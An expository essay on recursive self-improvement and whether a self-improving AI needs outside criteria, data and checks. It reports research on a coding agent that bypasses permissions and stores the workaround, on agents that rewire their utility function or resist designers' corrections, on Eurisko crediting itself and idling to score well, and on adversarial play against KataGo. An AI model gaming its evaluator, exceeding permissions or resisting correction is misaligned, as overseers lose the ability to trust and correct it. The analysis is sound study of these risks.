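# Recursive self-improvement and the bootstrap problem: what a self-improving system must take from outside itself

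## What recursive self-improvement is and what the bootstrap problem asks

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system produces a better version of itself, which is then better at producing the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The bootstrap problem is whether such a process can continue using only what the system already has, or whether it needs something external at each step, such as new information, a standard of success, or a check that the system does not control.

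The question matters for catastrophic risk because nothing external would slow a self-improvement loop that needs no outside input, so its capabilities could grow faster than people can respond. Without outside correction, it could also go wrong without anyone noticing, and both could happen at once.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a program sorts lists and can rewrite its own sorting routine. It proposes a new version of the routine, then times both versions on the same ten thousand lists. If the new version is faster, the program replaces the old one with it, and the next round starts from the changed program.

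The part that proposes changes is called the improver, the timing test is the evaluator, and the rule "keep it if it is faster" is the gate. All three rely on a criterion, the standard by which a change counts as an improvement, which here is speed.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, write the same cycle for AI systems in general. In round $t$ the system has a state $S_t$, which covers its computing substrate, model parameters and whatever it has stored, such as memories and tools. An updater uses $S_t$ and some experience $X_t$ to generate candidate changes. A selection step guided by the evaluator picks one change $\Delta_t^{\star}$, and a final step commits it, so that $S_{t+1} = F(S_t, \Delta_t^{\star})$. The formula doesn't guarantee that $S_{t+1}$ is better than $S_t$, which depends on how good the evaluator is.

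In the sorting example, a programmer supplied the timing test, the lists, the clock and the decision that speed matters. These are external grounding, meaning information, standards or test results that the system did not produce and cannot alter. The programmer also has to get them right. If the test measures only time, the fastest possible routine returns the list unsorted, and the gate accepts it. Running time was a proxy, a measurable score that stood in for what the programmer wanted, and nothing in the clock's readings could have shown that the lists should be in order.

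### When improvement is recursive

The sorting program improves itself, but it is not recursive, because a faster sorting routine does not help it write better ones (or helps only a little, if its search for rewrites involves a lot of sorting). Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, requires that a system get "better at getting better". His example of a loop that falls short is an optimising compiler, which rewrites programs to run faster. Applied to its own source code, it might become 20 percent faster on the first pass, 3 percent faster on the second, and no faster after a few more (the figures are illustrative). The gains stop because it has applied all its optimisations and has not gained any new ones. A system that buys more memory of a type it already has also falls short, because it performs better without getting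 better at improving itself. A system that engineered a faster type of memory would qualify. Yampolskiy knew of no working software that met his definition, a failure that critics attributed to a "bootstrap fallacy".

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, defines recursive improvement in a way that could in principle be measured. He counts the work, roughly the computation, that a system needs to produce an improvement. A recursive gain occurs when a successor that the system helped to create can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same work and the same information. For example, one version might need 100 hours of computation to find a speed-up, and its successor 80 hours to find a comparable one. Sunehag speaks of recursive improvement only if the gains continue across generations while the evaluator, the boundary of the system and the method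 of counting work all stay the same. Otherwise, a system could appear to improve with less and less work by relaxing its own test in every round. Fast progress is weak evidence of recursion because, as Sunehag points out, having more people and machines working at once can speed up progress in calendar time even while each improvement takes more total work.

By these standards, the evidence so far is modest. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) classifies programs that search for better programs under largely fixed rules as precursors of recursive self-improvement, not complete instances of it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) concludes that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later changes, but finds no study that establishes unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

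What counts as outside help depends on what "self" refers to, a question Salvaggio (2026) raises in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The system can be more than a single program that edits its own code. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together. Sunehag gives a smaller example, in which a language model runs inside a controller, a program that builds its prompts and checks its answers, as models often do. The prompts are outside input if the system is the model alone, but the system's own product if it includes the whole workflow. Defining the system broadly enough removes almost any outside dependence (an AI laboratory, staff included, needs no outside researchers), so the claim that a system improves itself unaided means little unless we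 know what the system includes.

### Bounded and open-ended self-improvement

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers on self-improving AI in their July survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which shares its main title with Wen's. They mainly distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which the system improves against a fixed evaluator outside itself, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and no fixed external anchor remains. An anchor is an evaluator or test set that the process can neither change nor train on.

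The sorting program's improvement is bounded. It gets faster until it can find no faster rewrite, then stops, and anyone can measure how far it got. If the program can also edit the timing test, it might swap the long lists for short ones, which would be cheating, or start to reward low memory use, which could be sensible. Both changes raise the score, and no fixed test remains to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues accordingly call bounded refinement convergent and open-ended improvement "divergent in principle". Nearly all the papers they surveyed study the bounded case, so most of the available evidence about self-improvement comes from loops whose evaluator somebody else supplied.

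A system can change its evaluator and still have an anchor outside itself. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a framework in which AI agents and the evaluators that score them improve together. In one experiment, a program that writes proofs for olympiad-level mathematics problems develops alongside a program that grades the proofs. The grader writes and changes its own marking scheme, but human grades from the International Mathematical Olympiad constrain it. Such a system fits neither of the survey's descriptions neatly, and it suggests that whether anything outside the loop constrains the evaluator matters more than whether the evaluator changes.

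The phrase "closed loop" has two meanings here. In their survey, Chen and colleagues use it for a system that generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. The bootstrap problem concerns a stricter case, a process that receives no outside data, test results or judgement after it starts. A theorem-proving program that trains itself overnight against a proof checker meets the survey's definition but not the stricter one, because every verdict comes from a checker that the program cannot alter.

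### Four things a loop may need from outside

A loop may need a criterion from outside itself. Somebody decided that the sorting program should be fast, and no amount of timing data would show whether speed should matter more than memory use.

The program may also need information about how it will be used. A routine that is fastest on random lists can be slow on lists that are already nearly in order. If users mostly sort nearly ordered lists, timing the program on random ones won't show how well the routine works for them.

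A self-improving system also needs an independent check, meaning an evaluator whose errors are unrelated to the improver's. If the same program writes both the routine and its test, a misunderstanding about, say, repeated items will go into both, and the faulty routine will pass. Chen and colleagues describe how tests that a language model writes along with its code tend to share the code's mistakes. Gong and colleagues show how such an error can last. In their example, a coding agent bypasses a permission with a workaround, completes the task, receives a high score and stores the workaround as a reusable skill. Later workflows use the skill, and a model trained on them may inherit it. The evaluator measures task completion but doesn't check whether the agent respected permissions, so each round confirms the mistake.

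Finally, there are resources. Every trial costs processor time, memory and electricity, and the program produces none of these.

A system may eliminate one of these needs but still have others. In "zero-data" self-play, a training method that Chen and colleagues discuss, a model writes its own practice problems and learns by solving them, which removes human-written tasks as a large source of outside information. But the method works best where a program can verify the answers, so it still needs a check, and it starts from a language model that has already learned from a great deal of human text.

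A system called A-Evolve-Training ran the entire post-training (the stages that follow a model's initial training on text) of a model with 30 billion parameters, over four rounds and several weeks, without human intervention. Its result came 8th of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. Partway through, its internal score was reaching record highs while its external performance did not move. The system detected the divergence and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that a loop can correct its own evaluator. But the correction depended on comparing the internal score with an external target, and people had set the objective and the space of changes that the system could search.

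Many disputes about whether recursive self-improvement has begun come from confusing these needs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves the term for an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company says it has not reached that stage and does not consider it inevitable. According to the essay, the growing delegation of AI development to AI systems points towards such a system if taken far enough and "given enough compute". A system could meet that definition and still depend on others for chips and power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise does not require independence from human infrastructure.

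Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay from November 2026, separates "weak recursion", in which a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, from "strong recursion", in which it plans and carries out the development of its successor autonomously. An OpenAI employee wrote it in a personal capacity, in response to a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. He calls this acceleration weak recursion because he suspects that human researchers very often specify the tasks, and because AI research runs on computing power which the laboratories have expanded enormously. The first objection concerns the criterion and the second concerns resources, so free computing power would not answer the first, and having AI systems choose all their own tasks would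 not answer the second. One could accept both and still think that AI systems will soon do nearly all the work of proposing and testing changes.

### How far different evaluators can be trusted

The gate can be no better than the score it acts on. Chen and colleagues rank the available signals by reliability, with formal verifiers at the top. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a program that trains itself to prove theorems can go through many rounds without accepting a false proof.

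Execution feedback comes next. It comes from running the program and observing what happens. Examples include the timing test and the scoring in FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best ones seed further attempts. FunSearch produced new mathematical constructions for the cap set problem, a question about how large certain sets of points can be. Tests are reliable for the cases they cover, but a program can pass them all and still fail on others.

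Learned judges, such as a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one, rank below tests. They agree with human raters about 80 percent of the time, but they tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. A system that trains against a judge can learn to exploit these biases.

The model's own confidence ranks lowest in reliability. A model might answer the same question twenty times and treat the most frequent answer as correct. This is attractive because it is easy and works for almost any question, but a mistake that the model makes consistently will score as well as a correct answer. In this ranking, less reliable checks apply to more questions. Few practical questions, for example, come in a form that a proof checker can read.

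According to Chen and colleagues, self-improvement has been strongest where the signals are strongest, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The most direct experiment they cite is the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside feedback. Informational change fell by 55 percent over the rounds. This is ambiguous by itself, since a model that had found a good answer would also stop changing it. The more telling result is that informational change rose again after a single verification step in the third round.

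A reliable signal is not enough, however. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lin, who trained models to write code with a pass-or-fail reward that a program could verify. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, within the same run. Success with strong signals also may not spread to tasks that lack them. Salvaggio argues that recent gains in coding and mathematics come largely from training on answers a machine can check, so they do not show that models are advancing in the other abilities their own improvement would require.

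Chen and colleagues also treat the choice of target as coming before the ranking and outside it. A proof checker can show whether a proof is valid, and timing two routines can show which is faster, but neither test can show whether the theorem was worth proving or the extra speed was useful.

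## Where the standard of improvement comes from

A programmer decided that the sorting program should be fast. A more capable program might make such decisions for itself, but there is an argument that it could not make the first one:

1. A change counts as an improvement only relative to some criterion.
2. If a system judges a change by the criterion it already has, it leaves that criterion unexamined.
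3. If it changes the criterion and judges the change by the new one, the change passes its own test.
4. So at least the first criterion must come from outside the system.

The conclusion is only that a self-improving system must take a criterion from outside itself once. The bootstrap problem concerns whether it needs external grounding at every step. Whether once is enough depends on what happens when the system keeps its first criterion or tries to replace it.

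### No organisation is good in itself

A new version of a program that gives the same answers in half the time looks like an improvement by almost any standard. Yampolskiy notes that such comparisons work for programs with one task but not for general-purpose ones, because a gain in one area can come with a loss in another. If an update makes a language model better at algebra but worse at translation, whether the model has improved depends on how much each ability matters, and measuring both more precisely won't settle that. Yampolskiy suggests approximating general intelligence with IQ tests suited to machines, but whoever writes the test decides how much each ability counts.

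In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, an early figure in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), argued that no organisation is good in any absolute sense. Rich connections between the parts of a brain, for example, are an advantage only if the parts of the environment are richly connected too. If the environment consists of many separate problems, a loosely connected brain adapts faster. Ashby called an organisation good if it keeps certain variables, such as body temperature, within certain limits, so something has to determine both the variables and the limits.

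Ashby also argued that a machine cannot change its own organisation from bad to good. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, a notebook page on his work, outlines the reasoning. By a machine's organisation, Ashby meant the rule $f$ that turns its present state $s$ into its next state, $f(s)$. A machine that reorganised itself would need a rule that depended on its own state, so that the next state was $f_s(s)$. But this expression depends only on $s$, so it is a single fixed rule, $g(s)$, and the organisation never changed. If the rule instead depends on an input from a second machine, it does change, but the first machine is not changing it alone, and the two machines together still follow a fixed rule.

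Ashby's argument sets no limit on how good a computer's programs can become, because it applies to the processor and memory taken together. The processor follows a fixed rule, yet the programs in memory can rewrite one another until nothing of the originals remains. The argument does show that in a deterministic machine that receives no input, the rule and the starting state determine everything that follows, including any standard the machine later adopts, and both of these come from outside the machine.

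In a passage reproduced by Principia Cybernetica Web, Ashby rejects the idea that machines can't select. A system that settles into an equilibrium leaves many states and stays in a few, and he counted this as selection. A marble in a bowl selects the bottom in this sense, whether or not the bottom is a good place for it.

Ashby's homeostat, an electrical machine, came closer to adapting. When one of its variables left a safe range, a higher level of the machine rewired the lower level at random, and kept doing so until the variables stayed in range. Jeffrey Goldstein, who introduced a 2004 reprint of Ashby's paper, attributes this behaviour purely to the random rewiring, not to any innate tendency of the machine to change itself. Ashby did not specify which wiring the homeostat should use, but he did choose the safe range.

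Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, concludes from Ashby's work that reorganising a system requires a separate, higher-level process, and that this process needs some standard of better and worse to change the system from bad to good. In one of his examples, two tennis players stop their match, agree on a new rule and start again. The same two people play the match and change its rules, so the higher-level process need not be a different person or machine. To improve the game, they need standards that the rules of tennis don't supply, such as whether they are enjoying it.

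### A gauge that confirms its own readings

The third step of the argument needs care, because a new criterion does not always favour the change that introduced it. If a program wrote and adopted the rule "discard every rule written by a machine", it would have to discard that rule too. Even when a new criterion passes its own test, that is poor evidence that the criterion is good. Philosophers have studied a closely related problem called bootstrapping.

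In *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), Jonathan Vogel describes a driver who trusts her petrol gauge. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. Together, these two beliefs imply that the gauge was right on this occasion. She does the same every day for a month. By the end, the gauge has apparently been right thirty times out of thirty, so she infers that it is reliable, even though she has never checked it against the tank.

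Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the view that a belief can be knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't know that the process is reliable. If the gauge works, every belief in the driver's chain seems to count as knowledge, and she ends up knowing that her gauge is reliable without having tested it. In *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002), Stewart Cohen argued that the same problem affects any theory that lets someone gain knowledge from a source before they know that the source is reliable.

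Philosophers disagree about where the driver goes wrong. Some say she can't learn the level of the tank from the gauge until she has some reason to trust it. That blocks the inference, but it doesn't explain where her first reason to trust anything would come from. Others accept each reading but deny that the readings together support the gauge, because her procedure could only have found the gauge accurate and would have given even one stuck on "full" a score of thirty out of thirty.

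The second diagnosis applies to self-improvement even if the philosophical dispute remains unsettled, because a model that grades its own answers is in the driver's position. She could fix her problem by putting a dipstick in the tank. Even a dipstick less accurate than the gauge could be useful, because its reading can differ from the gauge's.

A tank's gauge can be checked with a dipstick because the tank's level doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. It is much less clear what fact could show that a program's criterion for improvement is right, for example that it ought to value speed over memory use. If the program is supposed to serve its users, the criterion can be checked against their wishes. If nothing outside the program determines what it is for, a change of criterion can't be mistaken, and calling it an improvement means very little.

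### Judging the future by present or future goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses what idealised agents would do if they could rewrite their own goals. At each step $t$, the agent chooses both an action and the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function $u$ gives a score between 0 and 1 to everything that has happened so far. A discount factor $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less.

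The agents differ in which utility function they use to judge the future. What Everitt and colleagues call a hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have by then. A realistic agent scores the whole future by the one it has now. If $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, the two agents maximise

$$Q^{\text{he}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q^{\text{re}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right].$$

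The terms inside the sums differ only in the subscript on $u$. The realistic agent's expectation must also account for how its modified successors would behave.

In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward, which its utility function returns unchanged. A bug lets the agent submit a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. To illustrate, if $\gamma = 0.9$, a score of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, while honest play averaging 0.5 per step adds up to 5. The hedonistic agent therefore submits the command, after which any move is as good as any other. Everitt and colleagues prove that always switching to a utility function that returns 1 is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent in any situation. An equivalent result holds for a version that correctly predicts what its successors will do, so better foresight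 doesn't prevent the switch.

The realistic agent could use the same command but doesn't. It judges the change by its present utility function, which depends on the reward its successor would earn, and a successor satisfied with any move would lose.

An agent that judges the future by its present goals can still damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues also describe an ignorant agent, which uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if its present policy will go on choosing its actions. It therefore expects modifying itself to make no difference, and has no reason to avoid harmful changes. They prove that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the first utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. The realistic agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own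 code.

These results make the second and third steps of the argument precise. A hedonistic agent judges each change to its criterion by the new criterion, and ends up with one that anything satisfies. A realistic agent keeps its criterion, including any flaws. If its designers want to correct a mistake in its utility function, the agent will resist. If they built it to revise its utility function as it learns more about what they want, it has a reason to remove that ability.

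The theorem about realistic agents rests on the strong assumptions that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do and chooses optimally from the start. It covers changes to the utility function but not to the evidence that goes into it, so the chess agent might still tamper with the chessboard program to make it report wins. Everitt and colleagues also point out that protection against self-modification is of little use if the original utility function was bad.

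### What Eurisko borrowed

Eurisko, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s, could revise some of its own standards. Its predecessor, AM, searched for interesting mathematical concepts by following heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to take an operation on two things and see what happens when both are the same, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. AM could not change its heuristics, but Eurisko treated its own as objects of study like any others, so it could apply heuristics to heuristics. For instance, if a rule was usually useless but occasionally very valuable, another rule proposed more specialised versions of it.

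*EURISKO: A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that gave each heuristic a numerical "worth". This number rose when the program credited the heuristic with a useful discovery, and it affected how often the program used the heuristic. One newly created heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat could not see why at first, but then found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers.

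Ordinary safeguards did not solve the problem, because the heuristics could have altered any safeguard stored in the program's code. Lenat finally put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not modify it. This protected the way the program assigned credit, but it did not show that the credited discoveries were worth making.

Lenat described another case in his 1997 essay *From 2001 to 2001*. He would leave Eurisko running overnight and sometimes find in the morning that it had stopped doing anything. It had changed its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, which meant it could score very well by doing nothing. Lenat again had to add a rule that the program could not change.

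Eurisko also designed fleets for a naval wargame set in space, and Lenat won a national tournament with them in 1981 and again in 1982. But he had supplied the starting concepts and heuristics. During the work, he also reviewed the results about every twelve hours of machine time, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He credited the first win about 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to Eurisko, and thought neither could have won alone.

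Hall writes in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that AM and Eurisko came closer than other programs to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but then stopped making progress. Lenat and John Seely Brown offered an explanation in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language whose basic operations are close to those of elementary mathematics, so a small random edit often produced something mathematically meaningful. Much of what looked like the program's good judgement therefore came from the language. Such edits worked badly on heuristics until Lenat designed a better way to represent them.

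Nearly everything known about these episodes comes from Lenat's own accounts, so it is hard to say how far Eurisko would have got without his daily pruning. The episodes do show that even a very simple program can find ways to satisfy its standards without doing the work.

### Whether borrowing once is enough

One could accept the argument but deny that it matters. People got their first standards from evolution and their parents, and nobody concludes that science therefore cannot progress. A self-improving system could likewise start with a criterion from its designers and need no other standard from outside. The realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' theorem works this way, as does the Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite serves its original utility function.

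This reply works if the first criterion was right. If the programmer forgot to require that the sorted list be in order, a realistic sorting agent would have a reason to defend the omission. A criterion that was right at first can also become wrong, for instance when the users' needs change. So borrowing a criterion once may be enough to keep a loop going, but the system will still need outside help to notice that it is pursuing the wrong thing.

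Natural selection seems to need no outside standard of improvement. Organisms with more surviving offspring become more common without anyone having to judge them. Hall points out that evolution faces the same search problem as AM and should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, he infers that some technique must keep the search manageable as complexity grows.

Evolution shows that a criterion need not come from a mind. But food, predators and climate do much of the selecting, and organisms did not produce most of these, so evolution is not a closed loop. Its criterion is also specific to reproduction. A breeder who wants sweeter apples can't rely on natural selection, which favours sweetness only where it helps the tree reproduce. In software, selection without a judge would favour programs that keep running and get copied. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar outcome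 with a different cause. In the worst case, a hedonistic agent that has given itself maximum utility has only one remaining goal, which is to survive and keep that utility. They mention computer viruses as very simple programs of this kind.

A more serious objection is that the argument treats a system's criterion as a single thing that must be judged either by itself or by its replacement. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared knowledge to a ship that its sailors must rebuild at sea. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others while they do it. John Rawls called a similar process in ethics reflective equilibrium. People adjust their general principles to fit their judgements about particular cases, and the judgements to fit the principles, until the two agree.

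A program could revise its standards in this way too. Suppose the sorting program has a speed test, a rule that the output must be in order, and a file of complaints from users. The complaints show that the speed test uses the wrong kind of list, so the program replaces the test and keeps the other two standards. It uses neither the old test nor the new one to evaluate this change. In a later round, it could use the new test to find out which complaints are mistaken. Given enough rounds, it might replace every standard it started with.

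This answers the dilemma in the second and third steps, but it doesn't make the system self-sufficient. The revision worked because the standards could conflict and because users kept sending complaints. If the program had written all three standards itself, they might all have contained the same mistake. People who start from different moral judgements can also reach different equilibria, each internally consistent. In Neurath's 1921 version of the comparison, the sailors use driftwood as well as the old beams. Tom Schaul's *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) includes, among its conditions for learning in a closed system, feedback that stays aligned with what an outside observer wants. Consistency among the system's own standards cannot guarantee that alignment.

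### Choosing what to work on

An AI system that does research needs a criterion for choosing which question to study before it has any results to judge. Chen and colleagues describe current systems as advanced in carrying out research but still limited in setting its direction. Better evaluators would help check whether a direction produced useful results, but they would not choose the direction, so it matters who specifies the tasks at AI laboratories.

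Their survey uses the term "frame lock-in" for a loop that keeps improving by a criterion that is no longer right. The sorting program might keep getting faster after its users have moved to a database that sorts their records anyway. Every test would be accurate and every accepted change would make the program faster, so nothing in the loop would reveal the problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their classification of self-improving systems has the same gap, because it records what a system improves and who validates the improvement but takes the objective as given. It also can't record whether a system carries lessons about method from one project to the next. They cite evidence of "scientific amnesia", in which behaviour improves across research campaigns but the system accumulates no knowledge of how to do research.

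Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) proposes a formal standard of what is interesting to a machine. Data are interesting to a learner to the extent that it is getting better at compressing them. If the learner needed 1,000 bits to store its observations and then finds a regularity that lets it store them in 800, the interest is 200 bits. A familiar pattern scores nothing because the learner has no more to learn from it. Random noise also scores nothing, since it has no pattern to find, so the learner would not get stuck watching noise as one that simply sought surprises would.

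Schmidhuber's measure, compression progress, lets a system choose its own questions, and it does track learning. But steady progress at compressing old railway timetables would score as highly as equal progress on a disease. The criterion also still comes from outside the system, since Schmidhuber chose it.

Later work makes the dependence on an observer explicit. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if its output continues to be both new to an observer and learnable by that observer, so different observers can classify the same system differently. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that hand-written measures of interest tend to fail once a system optimises for them, and instead uses a language model to pick out tasks that people would find interesting. The model learned its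 notion of interest from human writing, so the criterion comes from the many people who produced that writing.

A system that proposes its own research also has to recognise which proposals could work. If it tended to overestimate how sound they are, it would test too many bad ideas. That would waste computing power, but a well-designed experiment can still expose an unsound idea. Experiments offer much less protection against sound proposals on unimportant questions, because those experiments may well succeed.

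## Whether a closed system can gain new knowledge

Ashby's 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* addresses how a machine could play better chess than the person who chose its every part. Ashby argued that it could if it had an outside source of random variation and selected among the variations by their results. For example, the machine could make a random change to how it picks moves, play a few hundred games with the new version, and keep the change if it wins more often. The designer has to know what counts as winning but doesn't have to know which changes will help.

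When a chess machine learns by making random changes to itself and selecting among them by the results of its games, only the selection depends on chess. Programmers today usually replace true randomness with pseudo-random numbers, which a short formula generates from a single starting value, and the machine would learn just as well from those. If they replaced the results of the games with coin flips, the machine would keep changing but never improve.

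In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Matt Mahoney (2008), a specialist in data compression, asked for a simulation in which agents improve themselves with no outside information on how to do it. He also ruled out random changes followed by selection through "an external fitness function not of the agent's choosing", which excludes Ashby's solution. Two results about information suggest that such agents could gain very little.

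### Two limits on information

The first result is the data processing inequality. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ between two things is the amount, in bits, by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Let $W$ be some fact about the world, $D$ the data a model trained on, and $S$ the text it then generates. The text depends on the world only through the data. There are two ways to add up what $D$ and $S$ together reveal about $W$, and they must agree:

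$$I(W;D) + I(W;S \mid D) = I(W;S) + I(W;D \mid S).$$

The second term on the left is zero, because $S$ adds no information about $W$ once $D$ is known. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so $I(W;S) \le I(W;D)$. A successor that trains on the generated text, the old data or both is another step in the same chain, so the same limit applies.

A pollster who asks 1,000 people how they will vote could use the answers to simulate a million more voters. The simulated poll would look far more precise, but it would contain no more information about the election than the original 1,000 answers.

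The second limit concerns the program itself. In *A model of RSI*, a message from September 2008, Mahoney announced a "rather trivial" self-improving program and a draft paper that tried to define the process rigorously. His bound uses algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity. This is the length $K(x)$ of the shortest program that outputs $x$. If a deterministic program $P_0$ rewrites itself without outside input, anyone who has $P_0$ and the number $n$ can reproduce its $n$th successor by running the process for $n$ rounds. Writing down $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so

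$$K(P_n) \le K(P_0) + \log_2 n + \text{smaller terms}.$$

After a million rounds, the program's complexity could have grown by only about 20 bits, less than three letters in an ordinary text file.

A program can exceed this bound by using true randomness, but this doesn't help it much. If it appended a thousand coin flips to its own code, it would almost certainly gain about a thousand bits of complexity without getting better at anything.

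### Why a simple program can still improve

Yampolskiy says the field's fundamental open problem is whether a system can intentionally invent "a more capable and so a more complex system". The main reply to both limits is that a more capable system need not be more complex or contain more information about the world.

In chess, the rules already determine the best play. A program a few pages long, barely more complex than the rules, could in principle find it by searching every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards to see which moves win. But chess has something like $10^{44}$ legal positions, so the program would not finish choosing its first move within the age of the universe. A real chess engine is longer and plays less than perfectly, but it moves within seconds. Someone who improves an engine may add no information that the rules did not already imply. They improve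 it by computing some of that information and storing it in a form that is quick to use.

*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains a similar reply to the claim that self-improvement needs outside information. An interpreter that can run any program has a small, fixed complexity, however complex the programs it runs. One participant accepted that a machine can build only machines it could already simulate, but pointed out that the new machine might run much faster than the simulation.

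The reply doesn't work for every ability. According to the same discussion, a program that can eventually predict all sequences up to a high level of complexity must itself be complex. A telephone directory is a more everyday example, since no amount of computation will produce a stranger's number from first principles. Mathematics and much of algorithm design resemble chess, while the side effects of a new drug are closer to the directory because someone has to observe them. Designing a better AI system probably involves both kinds of knowledge.

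In *On Solomonoff Induction in Large Language Models and the Limits of Self-Improving*, Zenil (2026) uses an experiment to separate the effect of computation from that of data. He took 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a sequence of zeros and ones, and had several predictors use the first 16 digits to predict the next 64. Guessing would get about half right. One predictor averaged the forecasts of all candidate rules that fitted the 16 digits. Its accuracy reached 0.748 as Zenil raised the maximum length of a rule's description from 4 to 26 bits, which let it consider more rules. A small neural network trained only on the same digits reached 0.544.

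The digits stayed the same throughout, so the gain came from searching further. But Zenil had written the collection of 11,250 possible rules, which contained the right answers and was a large piece of outside information. His preferred method, which gives more weight to rules with shorter descriptions, also did worse on average (0.654) than weighting all the compatible rules equally.

### What went into AlphaZero and what came out

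The best-known example of a program that improved by computation is AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) describe in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*. Its neural network takes a chess position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then uses the network to explore promising continuations, running 800 simulations for each move during training, and produces better move probabilities than the network's first guess. The program plays both sides of a game this way. After the game, training moves the network's probabilities towards those the search found and its estimates towards the actual result. The improved network makes the next search better, which gives the network better move probabilities to learn from.

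AlphaZero learned chess starting from random play and used no human games. DeepMind supplied the rules, including which results count as a win, a draw or a loss, along with the network's design, the search method and about 5,000 specialised processors to generate games. The program played some 44 million games against itself over nine hours of training. After about four hours, it was stronger than Stockfish, then a leading chess engine. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

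Each of the 44 million results followed from the rules and the moves, so in the sense of the data processing inequality, no information entered after the rules did. But the rules determined the result of each game in a way that training could not change. If the network overrated a position, it lost games from that position, however confident its estimate had been. Zenil therefore does not count such systems as closed, since the rules and the outcome stay the same even when every game is synthetic. Someone who draws the boundary around both the network and the rules could just as well call the whole system closed.

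Schaul argues that a system closed off from all outside input can master any desired ability if its feedback is informative and aligned with what an outside observer wants, its experience covers enough of the possible situations, and it has enough capacity and resources. He thinks a system that meets these conditions and learns by exchanging language with itself could go far beyond its initial data.

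In chess, the result of the game supplies the feedback. It is harder to guarantee that self-play will cover all the positions that matter, even in a game with fixed rules. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes programs trained to exploit KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing itself. The attack won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, mostly by causing it to misjudge large circular groups of stones. Such positions were presumably rare when KataGo played itself. Game results could have exposed the weakness at any time, but only if those positions had come up.

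Outside games and formal mathematics, the feedback condition is the difficult one to meet. There are no fixed rules for checking whether a historical explanation is right, and a model that learns from its own rewards may make the same mistakes in judging its answers as in producing them. Schaul proposes that a system could play many narrow language games, each with its own scoring method. This makes feedback easier to obtain within each game, but someone still has to make sure that a system that wins the games has the ability they wanted.

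### What happens when models copy themselves

A model that trains only to reproduce its own output doesn't even have a score. Perfect copying would leave it unchanged, but each generation learns from a finite sample, so rare things get lost. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand of the words a model writes, and its successor learns from 1,000 words of that output. The chance that the word doesn't appear is $(1 - 0.001)^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. If the successor learns word frequencies only from the sample, it will never use the missing word, and neither will any later generation. Common words can also become more or less frequent, but those changes can reverse.

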